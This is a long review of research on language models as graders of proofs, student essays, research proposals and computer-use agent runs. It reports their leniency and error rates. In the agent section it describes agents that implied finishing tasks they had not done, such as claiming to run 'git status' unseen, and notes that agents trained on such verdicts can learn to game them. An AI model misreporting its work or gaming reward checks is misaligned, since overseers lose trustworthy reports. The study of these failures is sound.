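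### Proofs that are almost right

Many of the flawed proofs were close to correct. In analysis, models often had high average scores of about 0.88 but lower pass rates, because many proofs got 0.75. These proofs had a sound structure and a subtle but fatal gap, such as confusing pointwise with uniform convergence. (A sequence of functions can approach its limit at every point without doing so at a common rate, and many theorems need the common rate.)

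A judge that raises such a proof from 0.75 to 0.9 is off by only 0.15, but it turns a fail into a pass. This helps explain how GPT-5.2 Pro's scores could differ from the experts' by an average of only 0.13 while it accepted 38% of flawed proofs. The judges were just as lenient when Gonzalez and colleagues asked them for a strict pass or fail, so the scale doesn't seem to be the cause of the leniency.

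One graph theory problem concerned the plane dual of a graph drawn without crossing edges. To make the dual, one puts a new vertex in each region of the drawing and joins two new vertices across every edge that separates their regions. The vertices of the original graph match the regions of the dual one to one only if the original graph is connected. Two separate triangles, for example, have six vertices, but their dual has five regions. The models that wrote the proofs assumed that the matching existed and never dealt with connectedness. A reader who checks such a proof line by line may find nothing false, because the error is a missing condition.

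In an algorithms problem about arbitrary graphs, models assumed that the graph was finite so that their induction would end. The experts routinely took off between 0.5 and 0.75 when a proof assumed finiteness or cited an advanced theorem instead of giving a central derivation. But the judges often gave partial credit for a persuasive structure or for following the prompt.

Presentation accounts for a small part of the leniency. Scores from Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick rose slightly with the density of LaTeX, the markup used to typeset mathematics, with correlations of about 0.17 and 0.16. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores showed no such relationship. Self-preference had almost no effect. Gonzalez and colleagues estimated that judging a proof from a model in the same family changed the score by between −0.014 and +0.033, after adjusting for the proof's quality and the judge's usual strictness.

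### The effect of a stricter rubric

Gonzalez and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 Pro's grades under the two rubrics to see whether more demanding instructions would bring them closer to the experts' grades. Under the expert rubric, the model's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.69 and differed from them by an average of 0.13. Under the course-specific rubric, the correlation was 0.67 and the average difference was 0.14. They call this "rubric insensitivity" and argue that the model's own standard for a correct proof largely overrides the rubric's instructions on what to penalise.

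That conclusion may be too strong. The experts graded with the expert rubric, so a judge that followed the course-specific rubric perfectly would be applying a different standard and might well agree with them less. The paper partly answers this objection by noting that the experts often penalised unexplained theorems anyway.

A correlation can also fail to reflect a change in strictness, because it stays the same if a judge lowers every score by the same amount. Under the stricter rubric, the judges' average score fell from 0.957 to 0.926 for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs and from 0.883 to 0.866 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The experts' average for Gemini's proofs was 0.91, so the rubric brought the judges' average closer to it. But a lower average could come from marking down sound proofs as well as flawed ones. The result is good evidence that this rubric didn't help GPT-5.2 Pro rank proofs more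 accurately, but weaker evidence that no rubric could make a judge less lenient.

### Competition proofs

Two other studies tested judges on proofs from mathematics competitions, and their judges did better than those in QEDBench. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 problems. Thirteen graders, all former participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their country's selection for it, judged 43% of the proofs correct.

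OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 90.8% of the test proofs. Two humans grading the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, that agreement rate implies that each grader is wrong about 5% of the time, and the same reasoning gives a similar error rate for GPT-5.

GPT-5's accuracy doesn't show whether its errors were mostly false accepts or false rejects. Gonzalez and colleagues cite the corpus among several studies in which model judges often overestimated proofs. The accuracy does limit how lenient GPT-5 can have been. If 57% of the proofs in the test were flawed, as in the whole corpus, and all of GPT-5's errors were false accepts, it would have accepted about 16% of the flawed proofs, well below GPT-5.2 Pro's 38.0% in QEDBench.

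The labels may be slightly lenient. When graders disagreed, it was usually because one of them had overlooked an error, and about 90% of the proofs had only one grader. If a grader misses a flaw that GPT-5 finds, GPT-5's correct rejection counts as a mistake. After the first several hundred proofs, the graders also saw notes from another model, o4-mini, about possible problems. Dekoninck and colleagues checked whether this made the graders agree with o4-mini more often and found no significant change.

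The direction of the errors is clearer in IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 solutions to 30 olympiad-style problems with expert grades from 0 to 7. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) counted a grade of 6 or 7 as a pass and tested three inexpensive open-weight models on the full set, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on a random 200 solutions. All five judges had a correct solution to compare with, and a later section examines this form of help.

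The table compares these judges with three from QEDBench. Some of the error rates and all the d′ and c values are calculated from the published results.

| Judge | Test | Flawed proofs accepted | Sound proofs rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | QEDBench | 74.8% | 2.5% | 1.3 | −1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | QEDBench | 39.6% | 12.3% | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | QEDBench | 38.0% | 8.7% | 1.7 | −0.5 |
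| Gemma-4-31B | IMO-GradingBench, all 1,000 | 27.8% | 4.7% | 2.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | IMO-GradingBench, all 1,000 | 18.2% | 11.1% | 2.1 | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | IMO-GradingBench, all 1,000 | 9.6% | 18.8% | 2.2 | +0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | IMO-GradingBench, 200 | 17.5% | 7.0% | 2.4 | −0.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | IMO-GradingBench, 200 | 18.2% | 10.5% | 2.2 | −0.2 |

Four of the five judges on IMO-GradingBench tend to be lenient, though less so than Maverick, and the fifth, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, is too strict. The evidence for Claude Opus 4.7 is thin, since it rests on the model passing 25 of 143 flawed proofs and failing 4 of 57 sound ones.

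The three open models have nearly the same d′, so they differ mostly in their thresholds. Grayzel's signed errors are consistent with this. On average across 400 of the proofs, Gemma-4-31B's grades were 0.51 points too high on the seven-point scale, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's were 0.79 too low, and GPT-OSS-120B's were almost exactly right. Accepting a proof only if all three models passed it would let through about 7% of the flawed proofs and reject 22% of the sound ones.

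Some of the leniency on this test comes from its answer format. The judges could answer only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so a judge that would have given a proof 4 or 5 had to choose between 1, a clear fail, and 6, a pass. All three open models passed 45 proofs that the human graders had failed, and 32 of those had a human grade of 4 or 5. Grayzel had GPT-5.5 grade 25 of the 45 without seeing any earlier grade. It agreed with the human grader on 15 and with the judges on 10, so at least some of these cases seem debatable.

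Grayzel also ran the same three models with the same prompt on a second set of competition proofs, ProofBench. Gemma-4-31B accepted only 8% of the flawed proofs, down from 28% on the first set, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash rejected 39% of the sound ones, up from 19%. A different mix of sound and flawed proofs wouldn't change these rates, so the second set must differ in the kinds of flaw it contains, in how close the proofs are to the pass mark, or in how strictly the experts graded them. A false-accept rate measured on one set of proofs may therefore not predict the rate on another well, even when both sets come from olympiad-style competitions.

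### Undergraduate essays

Few essays are simply right or wrong in the way proofs are, and most get marks within a fairly narrow range. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) studied 761 psychology assignments from the University of Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan University and the University of Nottingham. Academic staff had already marked them for students' degrees. Marks run from 0 to 100. A mark of 70 or above is a First, the 60s are an upper second, the 50s a lower second and the 40s a Third, and anything below 40 fails.

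The three judges were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each model, Corsi and colleagues tried 27 prompts on a fifth of the assignments and chose the one that gave the most accurate marks. They then used the chosen prompts to test the models on the other 608 assignments.

All three models gave marks closer to the middle of the range than human markers did. When human markers gave one assignment 10 marks more than another, the models gave it only about 2.5 to 3 marks more on average. They marked assignments with human marks below 50 higher by 11.6 marks, and Firsts lower by 11.9. Their marks for assignments in the low 60s were about the same as the human marks.

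Averaged over all assignments, Claude's marks were 3.6 too low, GPT-5.4's were 2.8 too low and Gemini's were 1.5 too low. This happened because the sample had many more strong assignments than weak ones. The next table applies the study's average errors to two invented classes of 100 students.

| Human mark | Models' average error | Students in stronger class | Students in weaker class |
|---|---|---|---|
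| Below 50 | +11.6 | 8 | 25 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 | 20 | 35 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 | 25 | 20 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 | 22 | 12 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 | 25 | 8 |
| Average error for the class | | −2.8 | +2.2 |

The models mark each kind of essay the same way in both classes, but their marking seems harsh in the first class and generous in the second.

At the pass mark, however, the models err only by passing work that should fail. If an assignment deserves 35 and the models add 11.6 marks, it gets about 47 and passes. A First that loses 12 marks still passes. Marking strong students down offsets the extra marks for weak ones in the average, but it doesn't reverse any of the wrong passes. A university that used these models to decide who passes would therefore over-credit weak work, even though its average mark had gone down.

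The models could inflate marks more for the weakest work. A straight line fitted to their combined marks predicts that an assignment with a human mark of 35 would get about 53, a lower second. But there were few failing assignments, all from Manchester Metropolitan. Corsi and colleagues also report no false-accept rate at the pass mark of 40, so the size of the problem there is inferred from the results for all work below 50.

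Corsi and colleagues found that adding 3.9 marks to all of Claude's grades, to correct their average, reduced its typical error from 7.4 marks to 6.7. But this would make the grades for the weakest assignments less accurate, because Claude was already over-marking them.

Noise in the human marks could produce some of this flattening, since each assignment had only one official mark. In earlier studies of university marking, correlations between pairs of human markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. If two markers spread their marks equally widely, a plot of one's marks against the other's has a slope equal to their correlation, so human noise might reduce the slope to about 0.47 at worst. The models' slopes were lower, between 0.25 and 0.30. The correlations come from other courses, but noise alone is unlikely to explain slopes this low.

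Some of the 27 prompts included a warning that language models tend to bunch marks in the middle and an instruction to use the full range where the evidence justified it. This improved none of the models and made Claude slightly less accurate. Giving a model the university's full marking rubric didn't help either, and it raised Gemini's typical error by about 1.3 marks. Telling the models what share of students usually got each class of degree made Claude and Gemini more accurate, but only by about half a mark.

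All three models also erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent. Their stated confidence did not help identify the errors. Claude gave the same confidence rating, 62 out of 100, in more than half of its gradings, and Gemini and GPT-5.4 were slightly more confident when their marks were further from the human mark.

Part of the difference between human and model marks may come from writing style. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each text, such as vocabulary range and sentence length. Human marks were reliably related to 5 of them, and the models' combined marks to 20. All three models gave higher marks to assignments with more complex sentences, but the humans did not. Models might therefore give a weak argument higher marks when it is written in elaborate prose, though the study found only a correlation.

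The results also varied between universities. The models' combined mark fell in the right degree class for 63% of Cambridge assignments, 53% of Nottingham's and 35% of Manchester Metropolitan's. The University of Cambridge's summary, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, advises that a human should always set the final mark, and attributes the variation to the range of grades at each university. The paper's own calculation doesn't support that as the main explanation. The models' typical error was 3.1 marks larger at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge, and the mix of grades accounted for only 0.4 marks of that difference. Even among assignments with human marks in the 60s, the error at Manchester Metropolitan was more than twice as large as at Cambridge. The assignments came from only 125 volunteers, so some of the variation may reflect the particular students who took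 part.

### Bioscience essays at Cardiff

A smaller study found the same squeezing of marks but a different average. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, took 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words, chosen to cover a wide range of marks. One academic had marked each essay on seven criteria. Two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, then marked the essays under four conditions:

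- the model had only the essay and the rubric;
- it had the same material but marked all the essays in a single chat;
- it also had human marks as a guide;
- it had human marks together with the markers' feedback.

According to a statistical fit to the results, the models gave essays that humans marked at 50 about 16 more marks, and those marked at 80 about 13 fewer. The models would therefore give the two essays roughly 66 and 67, barely separating a modest pass from an outstanding essay. The real differences between human and model marks may be smaller, because the fit included marks for individual criteria, which are noisy since each came from a single human marker.

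Unlike the models in the study by Corsi and colleagues, these were usually generous on average too. The human average was 66.1, and the models' average was higher in seven of the eight combinations of model and condition, though one of those seven differences was too small to be statistically reliable. Both models were most generous when they marked all the essays in one chat, GPT-4o by 7.1 marks and GPT-5.1 Instant by 7.3. Kay and colleagues speculate that the models' marks drifted upwards as the chat went on, but they didn't test this. Showing the models human marks reduced the inflation in most cases but didn't remove it.

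The two studies found different results for the average mark because the models' marks clustered around different points. In the three-university study they clustered around 61, a little below the human average of about 63.5. In the Cardiff study the models' averages were mostly between 67 and 73, above the human average. In both studies the weakest essays gained marks because their human marks were well below the range where the models' marks clustered.

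The errors on individual essays were much larger than the averages suggest. The models' overall marks ranged from 24 below the human's to 21 above. Times Higher Education reported a 40-mark gap between a model and a human, but only on one criterion, how well the essay was organised.

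## What happens when models approve research proposals and agents' work

Language models also decide whether a research proposal should go ahead and whether a software agent has done what its user asked. Most models approve the majority of weak proposals, but they catch most failed agent runs. The failed runs they miss are mainly ones that look finished but aren't.

### Research proposals without their results

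Ho and colleagues built SoundnessBench from papers submitted between 2022 and 2026 to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. ICLR reviewers score each paper's soundness out of four. The team started with 35,209 submissions and kept those whose reviewers agreed closely. Of these, they labelled 641 papers with an average score above 3 as sound and 458 with an average below 2 as flawed. They left out the rest, so the flawed papers aren't borderline cases.

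A language model then turned each paper back into a proposal by extracting the hypothesis and the planned experiments, with their datasets, baselines and metrics, and leaving out every result. To check the extraction, GPT-5.4 split each proposal into individual claims and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared them with the paper. The judges saw only the hypothesis and the planned experiments.

One flawed proposal, which reviewers had given a score of 1.0, was to use the absolute value as a neural network's activation function, the simple function that each unit applies to its input. The predicted benefit was more "individualized" representations. The only planned test was on MNIST, a small and very easy set of handwritten digits, with the generated images compared by eye.

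Twelve models had to write a step-by-step justification for each proposal and then rate the proposal's rigour as high or low. On average, they accepted 91.9% of the sound proposals and 74.0% of the flawed ones. If half the proposals were sound, a model's approval would raise the chance that a proposal was sound from 50% to only about 55%. Its rejections would be more useful, since about 76% of the rejected proposals would be flawed.

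The false-accept rate was high in every year and nearly every field. It ranged from 67% for 2022 papers to 80% for 2023 papers. Across fields, it ranged from about 50% in neuroscience and cognitive science to 89% in applications to vision, audio and language, though some fields had few proposals.

### What a stricter prompt changed

Ho and colleagues also tried what they call an aggressive prompt. They told the model to act as a strict area chair (the person who oversees a group of reviews), rate a proposal low unless the evidence of rigour was clear, and treat missing or ambiguous information as a reason to reject it.

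The mean false-accept rate fell from 74.0% to 19.9%, but the models also accepted far fewer of the sound proposals (36.2%, down from 91.9%). In a pile with equal numbers of sound and flawed proposals, the share of approved proposals that are sound would rise from 55% to about 65%.

In signal detection terms, these averages give a d′ of about 0.75 under the standard prompt and 0.49 under the strict one, while the threshold c rises from −1.02 to +0.60. These values come from rates averaged over 12 quite different models, so they don't describe any particular judge. The fall in d′ may come from the averaging or from unequal spreads, but the change in c is too large to explain that way. The strict prompt turned very lenient judges into strict ones, but there is no sign that it helped them tell sound proposals from flawed ones.

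Under the strict prompt, the models rejected 61.3% of the sound proposals from papers that the conference had also selected for a talk or a spotlight, compared with 63.8% of all sound proposals. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal from the selected papers. Ho and colleagues checked these papers separately because reviewers may have missed flaws in some of the "sound" proposals, which the strict prompt would then have been right to reject.

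### Judging from the proposal alone

The ICLR reviewers had read complete papers, including the results. A model that approves a good plan hasn't over-credited it, even if the resulting paper got a low soundness score because the authors ran the experiments badly or drew conclusions that the results didn't support.

To answer this objection, Ho and colleagues had experts judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. The models' mean false-accept rate on these proposals was 65.3% with the reviewers' labels and 64.8% with the experts' labels, so changing the labels made almost no difference. Both rates are lower than the headline figure of 74.0% because of which proposals were in the sample. Where the two sets of labels agreed, the rate was 63.3%.

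The two sets of labels also allow a rough human comparison, which the paper doesn't make. Its percentages imply that 119 of the 327 proposals were sound and 208 flawed according to the reviewers' scores, while the experts considered only 86 sound. Those 86 included 69 of the proposals classed as sound by the reviewers' scores and 17 of those classed as flawed.

| Who judged the 327 proposals | Accepted of those reviewers rated sound | Accepted of those reviewers rated flawed |
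|---|---|---|
| Models, standard prompt (mean) | 83.5% | 65.3% |
| Models, strict prompt (mean) | 26.7% | 15.8% |
| Human experts | 58% | 8% |

The experts were strict too, but they accepted about twice as many sound proposals as the models did under the strict prompt, and half as many flawed ones. This is fairly good evidence that the text of a proposal contains signs of weakness that the models didn't use. The comparison may somewhat overstate the experts' advantage, because they could have recognised some of the papers, and the relabelling that left these 327 proposals may have removed unclear cases. Ho and colleagues say that the expert labels don't establish the best that humans can do.

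The averages also hide large differences between models. The next table uses the experts' labels.

| Judge | Sound accepted, standard prompt | Flawed accepted, standard prompt | Sound accepted, strict prompt | Flawed accepted, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.8% | 26.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 64.6% | 52.0% | 16.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.4% | 48.0% | 9.1% | 3.8% |
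| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 65.1% | 31.4% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 94.6% | 74.4% | 44.4% |
| Mean of all 12 | 91.1% | 64.8% | 32.5% | 15.0% |

Under the standard prompt, GPT-5.4's threshold was close to neutral (c ≈ +0.05), so it had almost no leniency to correct. The strict prompt made it reject everything, which made it useless as a filter.

The strict prompt did not make Claude Opus 4.6 noticeably better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones, although its macro F1, a score that averages performance on the two groups, rose from 54.9 to 67.8. Under both prompts, its acceptance rate was about 35 points higher for sound proposals than for flawed ones, so it would be right about 68% of the time given equal numbers of each. Its F1 rose because the experts considered nearly three quarters of these proposals flawed, and a stricter judge does better on a sample like that.

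Llama 3.3 70B did benefit from the strict prompt. Under the standard prompt it accepted nearly everything, so it could hardly show any ability to tell good work from bad. Under the strict prompt, the gap between its acceptance rates grew from 5 points to 30. Because the same wording helped this judge and made another much worse, anyone who wants to use a stricter prompt should test it on the model they intend to use.

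### Literature searches, familiar papers and proposal length

A human reviewer would usually know the literature, but the models had only the proposal. Ho and colleagues therefore tested ScholarEval, an existing system that searches for related papers published before a cutoff date. It scores each method in the proposal from 0 to 10 and averages the scores. They compared it with ordinary prompting on 396 proposals for which ScholarEval could score at least 80% of the methods.

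With a pass mark of 5 or 6, ScholarEval accepted every proposal. At 7 it rejected fewer than 3% of the flawed ones. At 8 it accepted 73.3% of the sound proposals and 65.7% of the flawed ones, which Ho and colleagues describe as a modest improvement because its macro F1 was higher than either prompt's. That improvement is doubtful because the gap between the two acceptance rates is only 7.6 points, compared with 16 points for the strict prompt on the same proposals. Only 108 of the proposals were flawed, so the 95% interval for the 7.6-point gap is wide, from about −3 to 18 points, and ScholarEval may not have been distinguishing sound proposals from flawed ones.

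The papers and their reviews are public, so the models may have seen them in training. This could have made them more likely to accept the proposals, although having seen the reviews should have made the flawed ones easier to reject. On papers from 2026, judged by models with training cutoffs before September 2025, the false-accept rate was 77.5%, slightly higher than on the full set. Masking the names of methods changed the rates by about one percentage point. Neither check suggests that the models accepted flawed proposals because they had seen the papers in training.

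The team also tried accepting or rejecting proposals based only on length, number of experiments or number of stated risks. These three rules rejected many sound proposals, whereas the models accepted many flawed ones. Ho and colleagues conclude that such surface features can't explain the models' optimism.

But the rules' errors also depend on their cutoffs, and the models do less well in the comparison if we look at how well each method separates sound proposals from flawed ones. The length rule accepted 63.3% of sound proposals and 41.5% of flawed ones, a gap of about 22 points. The average model's gap was 18 points under the standard prompt and 16 under the strict one. The length rule had some advantage, because the team set its cutoff halfway between the average lengths of sound and flawed proposals, which the models didn't know. Even so, a model that reads the whole plan should easily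 beat a word count. Length probably works here because papers with more thorough experiments produce longer proposals.

Ho and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, and a base model with its instruction-tuned version, which later sections take up.

### Obvious flaws and subtle ones

Ho and colleagues tested whether the models approved so much because they paid little attention to the experiments. They took 100 sound proposals and replaced the datasets and metrics with ones from a different field, leaving the hypothesis unchanged. A proposal about speech might end up with a test unrelated to speech. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

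GPT-5.4 clearly does read the experiments. But it was the least lenient of the five models in the table above, and the paper doesn't report the test for any other model. The planted flaw was also glaring. GPT-5.4 accepted about 35% of the naturally flawed proposals in the full benchmark, so this test alone would have missed most of the problem. The paper leaves tests of subtler planted flaws, such as missing baselines and leaked data, for later work.

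Its appendix includes two flawed proposals that Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all approved.

The first, MUTUD, would train a model on both sound and video and then run it on only one of the two. According to the hypothesis, this takes less computation than running it on both. The proposal includes an efficiency comparison, but all its listed metrics measure output quality. GPT-5.4 flagged the lack of any speed or memory measure as important but still gave a high rating. Claude Opus 4.6 also flagged it but suggested that the measurements might be implicitly covered. Gemini 3.1 Pro's assessment was entirely favourable. The reviewers had other complaints, mostly about unfair comparisons, missing analyses and lack of novelty, and some of these would be hard to see without the paper or the literature.

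The second, FreeLM, proposed a small language model that could do many tasks without being tuned for each one. It would compare the model with much larger ones, including GPT-3, on a standard set of language tasks. The reviewers objected that the comparison was unfair because FreeLM had been trained on data from the same tasks.

A careful reader could have worked out from the proposal that FreeLM had already trained on at least two of the tasks in the main comparison. One experiment removes four datasets from the training data so that they can serve as unseen tasks, and two of them, MRPC and RTE, also appear in the main comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro praised that experiment as a rigorous test but didn't notice what it implied about the main comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 worried that the models differed greatly in size, which if anything puts FreeLM at a disadvantage. GPT-5.4 came closest, warning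 that the training format might give FreeLM an advantage on the tests, but it reasoned that if it had to choose between high and low, the proposal was closer to high.

Both faults described at the start appear here. Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to have missed the flaws, while GPT-5.4 found at least part of the problem both times but did not mark the proposal down enough for it. The comments are fairly good evidence of this, since the models wrote them before their ratings. Ho and colleagues hypothesize that models give too little weight to weaknesses they have identified, especially if they take a high rating to mean only that a proposal has no fundamental flaw. Two hand-picked examples can't show how common this is.

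The wording of the prompt may have contributed. It associated the low rating with vague hypotheses, missing controls and fundamental flaws, and the high rating with rigorous experiments. A decent plan with one serious gap fits neither description well. A third rating for such plans might show how many of the approved plans the model would have rated lower if it had a middle option, though the paper doesn't report trying one.

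### Agents that operate computers

Judging an agent's work should be easier than judging a plan, because the work has already happened and left a record. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested judges on agents that use a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The record of each run consists of screenshots, the agent's stated reasoning and its actions. The judge has to decide whether the agent completed the task.

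The benchmark has 1,019 runs on websites, Android phones, Windows and Ubuntu, some of them 100 steps long. Three annotators labelled each run independently, and all three agreed on 75% of the runs. Two senior reviewers settled the rest and discarded runs with quality problems. The final labels are 440 successes and 579 failures. An answer that the agent guessed or remembered without checking it on the computer counts as a failure even if it is correct, and the judges' instructions included the same rule.

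Each of 27 models read the full text record and the last five screenshots, then gave a verdict. The table shows six of these models. The hard set has 284 runs, 70% of which are failures, and consists mostly of runs on which the annotators had disagreed.

| Judge | Successes accepted, all runs | Failures accepted, all runs | Successes accepted, hard set | Failures accepted, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
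| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 11.1% | 69.8% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 12.2% | 66.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 19.7% | 90.7% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 7.8% | 30.2% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 31.0% | 90.7% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 53.7% | 98.8% | 98.5% |

These false-accept rates are far lower than those for research proposals, but most judges still lean towards acceptance. On average, the 27 judges accepted about 23% of the failed runs and rejected about 7% of the successful ones. GPT-5.2 was an exception and rejected more than a quarter of the successful runs.

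Sun and colleagues report that wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall, and by about two to one for the strongest judges. The rates they publish for each judge imply a higher overall ratio, above four to one. These ratios are partly due to the benchmark containing more failures than successes. Claude Opus 4.8 was only slightly lenient, accepting 11.1% of the failures and rejecting 8.9% of the successes. For the weaker judges, the difference between the two error rates is much too large for the benchmark's mix to explain.

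The bias also appeared on OSWorld, an existing test of desktop agents. Wrong acceptances made up 88% of the errors by eight judges, even though most runs in Sun and colleagues' sample had succeeded, which gave the judges more chances to wrongly reject than to wrongly accept. A few of these acceptances may have been correct, because the reference verdicts came from human-written checking programs, which sometimes fail correct work.

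The most common mistake was accepting a task that the agent hadn't finished. It accounted for two thirds of all errors and at least 48% of each judge's errors. In one case, the task required the agent to run the command "git status" in a terminal. The agent implied that it had, but neither the command nor its output ever appeared on screen. In another, the agent entered a plausible formula in a spreadsheet and saved the file, but the formula returned zero even though the cells it used visibly contained other values.

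On the hard set, Claude Opus 4.8 was right 69.7% of the time, no better than a judge that rejected everything. Its verdicts were still informative, because it accepted 70% of the successes and only 30% of the failures, while Qwen3-VL-30B accepted nearly all of both. The hard set consists of runs chosen for being hard to judge, so these rates don't estimate how often a judge would err in ordinary use. The rates matter more when the judge's verdicts are used as training rewards, because an agent can then learn to produce such runs.

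I would not use d′ to summarise the results for all runs. The small model Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 92% of the failures in the hard set, yet it would get a d′ of about 3.1, higher than Claude Opus 4.8's 2.6.

The likely reason is that the failures fall into two groups. Even weak judges reject runs whose records plainly show the failure, but only the better judges catch any of the failed runs that read like successes. This violates the assumption that failed runs follow a single bell curve.

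### What the judges rely on

Sun and colleagues changed the judges' input one part at a time to see which parts affected the verdicts. Showing three final screenshots instead of five changed average accuracy by less than half a point, and varying the number from 1 to 16 produced no trend. Removing the text record of the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points. It also changed 22.7% of the verdicts, compared with 6–9% when the same judge was rerun on the same input with some randomness in its output.

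They conclude that judges rely much more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, and that a confident claim of success therefore fools them. The first conclusion is well supported, but the judges in the screenshot tests always had at least one screenshot, so those tests show only that extra screenshots added little.

The second part is plausible but less certain. Accuracy fell when the text was missing, so the text helped the judges more often than it misled them. The record also includes both what the agent did and what it said about it. Removing only the agent's reasoning, while keeping its actions, lowered accuracy by just 1.8 points. A more direct test would change only the agent's closing claim and count how many failed runs the judge then accepts.

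Long runs are harder to judge. On OSWorld, accuracy fell from 76% to 57% once runs went past 16 steps, and the false-accept rate rose from 20% to 37%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to judges seeing only the last five screenshots, which are too few to confirm a long task. But extra screenshots didn't help on their own benchmark, so the judges may also be failing to use the screenshots they get.

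Judges were also generous about the quality of successful runs. They rated whether the agent had stayed within the task or caused side effects, such as adding an item to a shopping cart and later removing it. Most judges gave the top rating almost regardless of what the agent had done. The best judge, GPT-5.5, averaged 58.7% correct across the two rating levels that occurred, while giving every run the same rating would have scored 50%.

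### Attempts to get better verdicts

Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to the highest setting increased its accuracy only slightly, from 89.0% to 90.4%. A majority vote among the top three judges beat the best single judge by only about a percentage point, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

Training made a bigger difference. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on about 97,000 judgments of agents' runs to produce OS-Shepherd-9B. Labelling that many runs by hand would have cost too much, so they used verdicts from strong models and kept only the runs on which almost all of those models agreed. A second, shorter round of training focused on failed runs that looked like successes.

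The share of failures the model accepted fell from 40.1% to 14.0%, and the share of successes it accepted fell from 98.9% to 86.6%. On the hard set, the share of failures accepted fell from 85.9% to 42.4%, and the share of successes from 97.7% to 66.3%. The first round produced most of the accuracy gain. According to Sun and colleagues, the second made the model stricter but left its ability to tell successes from failures essentially unchanged. The strict prompt had a similar effect on the judges of research proposals, but it pushed them to reject nearly everything.

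The method is limited because its training labels come from judges that share the bias. If all of them accept the same failed run, it is labeled a success in the training data. The trained model, OS-Shepherd-9B, still improved when measured against the benchmark's human labels. A modest round of agent training needs about 51,200 verdicts, which would cost roughly $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B.

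## Whether more capable models over-credit less

More capable models are usually better at telling sound work from flawed work, but they don't reliably accept less of the flawed work. Some have such low acceptance thresholds that they approve more flawed work than weaker models do.

One model can be more capable than another because it is larger, newer, or able to solve more of the problems it has to mark. These advantages often go together, but they affect over-crediting differently.

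### Larger models in the same family

The cleanest evidence on the effect of model size comes from SoundnessBench, where models judge research proposals without seeing the results. Ho and colleagues tested six models from the Qwen3.5 family, with between 2 billion and 122 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Models in one family share much of their training, so comparing them isolates the effect of size better than comparing models from different companies.

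Under the standard prompt, the model with 2 billion parameters (2B) accepted 69.0% of the flawed proposals and the 35B model accepted 80.8%. On those figures alone, the larger model looks like the worse judge. But its acceptance of sound proposals rose by more, from 71.8% to 92.8%. Ho and colleagues publish only these rates, and the signal detection values below are arithmetic on them:

2B: d′ = 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08 and c = −½(0.58 + 0.50) = −0.54

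35B: d′ = 1.46 − 0.87 = 0.59 and c = −½(1.46 + 0.87) = −1.17

So the larger model discriminates better and is also more lenient. If the 35B model had kept the 2B model's threshold, we would expect it to accept about 60% of the flawed proposals and 80% of the sound ones. Better discrimination alone would therefore have lowered the false-accept rate by about 9 points, but the lower threshold added about 21.

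The difference in discrimination is too large to be chance. An approximate 95% interval for d′ is −0.08 to 0.24 for the 2B model and 0.39 to 0.79 for the 35B model. The 2B model rated about 70% of proposals "high" regardless of their quality, so it may not have been distinguishing between them at all. That is different from detecting a proposal's weaknesses and rating it "high" anyway.

The 35B model's rejections are much more informative than the 2B model's. Given 100 sound and 100 flawed proposals, the 2B model would reject 28 of the sound ones and 31 of the flawed ones, so a rejection from it is almost no evidence of a flaw. The 35B model would reject 7 sound proposals and 19 flawed ones. Its approvals are hardly more informative than the 2B model's, since 53% of the proposals it approved would be sound, compared with 51%.

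A d′ of 0.59 is still poor, since the rule that accepted or rejected proposals by their length reached about 0.55 on the same benchmark.

Ho and colleagues conclude that larger models are more permissive towards weak proposals. Their results support this between 2B and 35B, but the trend doesn't continue with their largest model.

| Qwen3.5 model | Sound accepted | Flawed accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
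| 2B | 71.8% | 69.0% | 0.08 | −0.54 |
| 27B | 92.5% | 76.4% | 0.72 | −1.08 |
| 35B | 92.8% | 80.8% | 0.59 | −1.17 |
| 122B | 90.6% | 73.4% | 0.69 | −0.97 |

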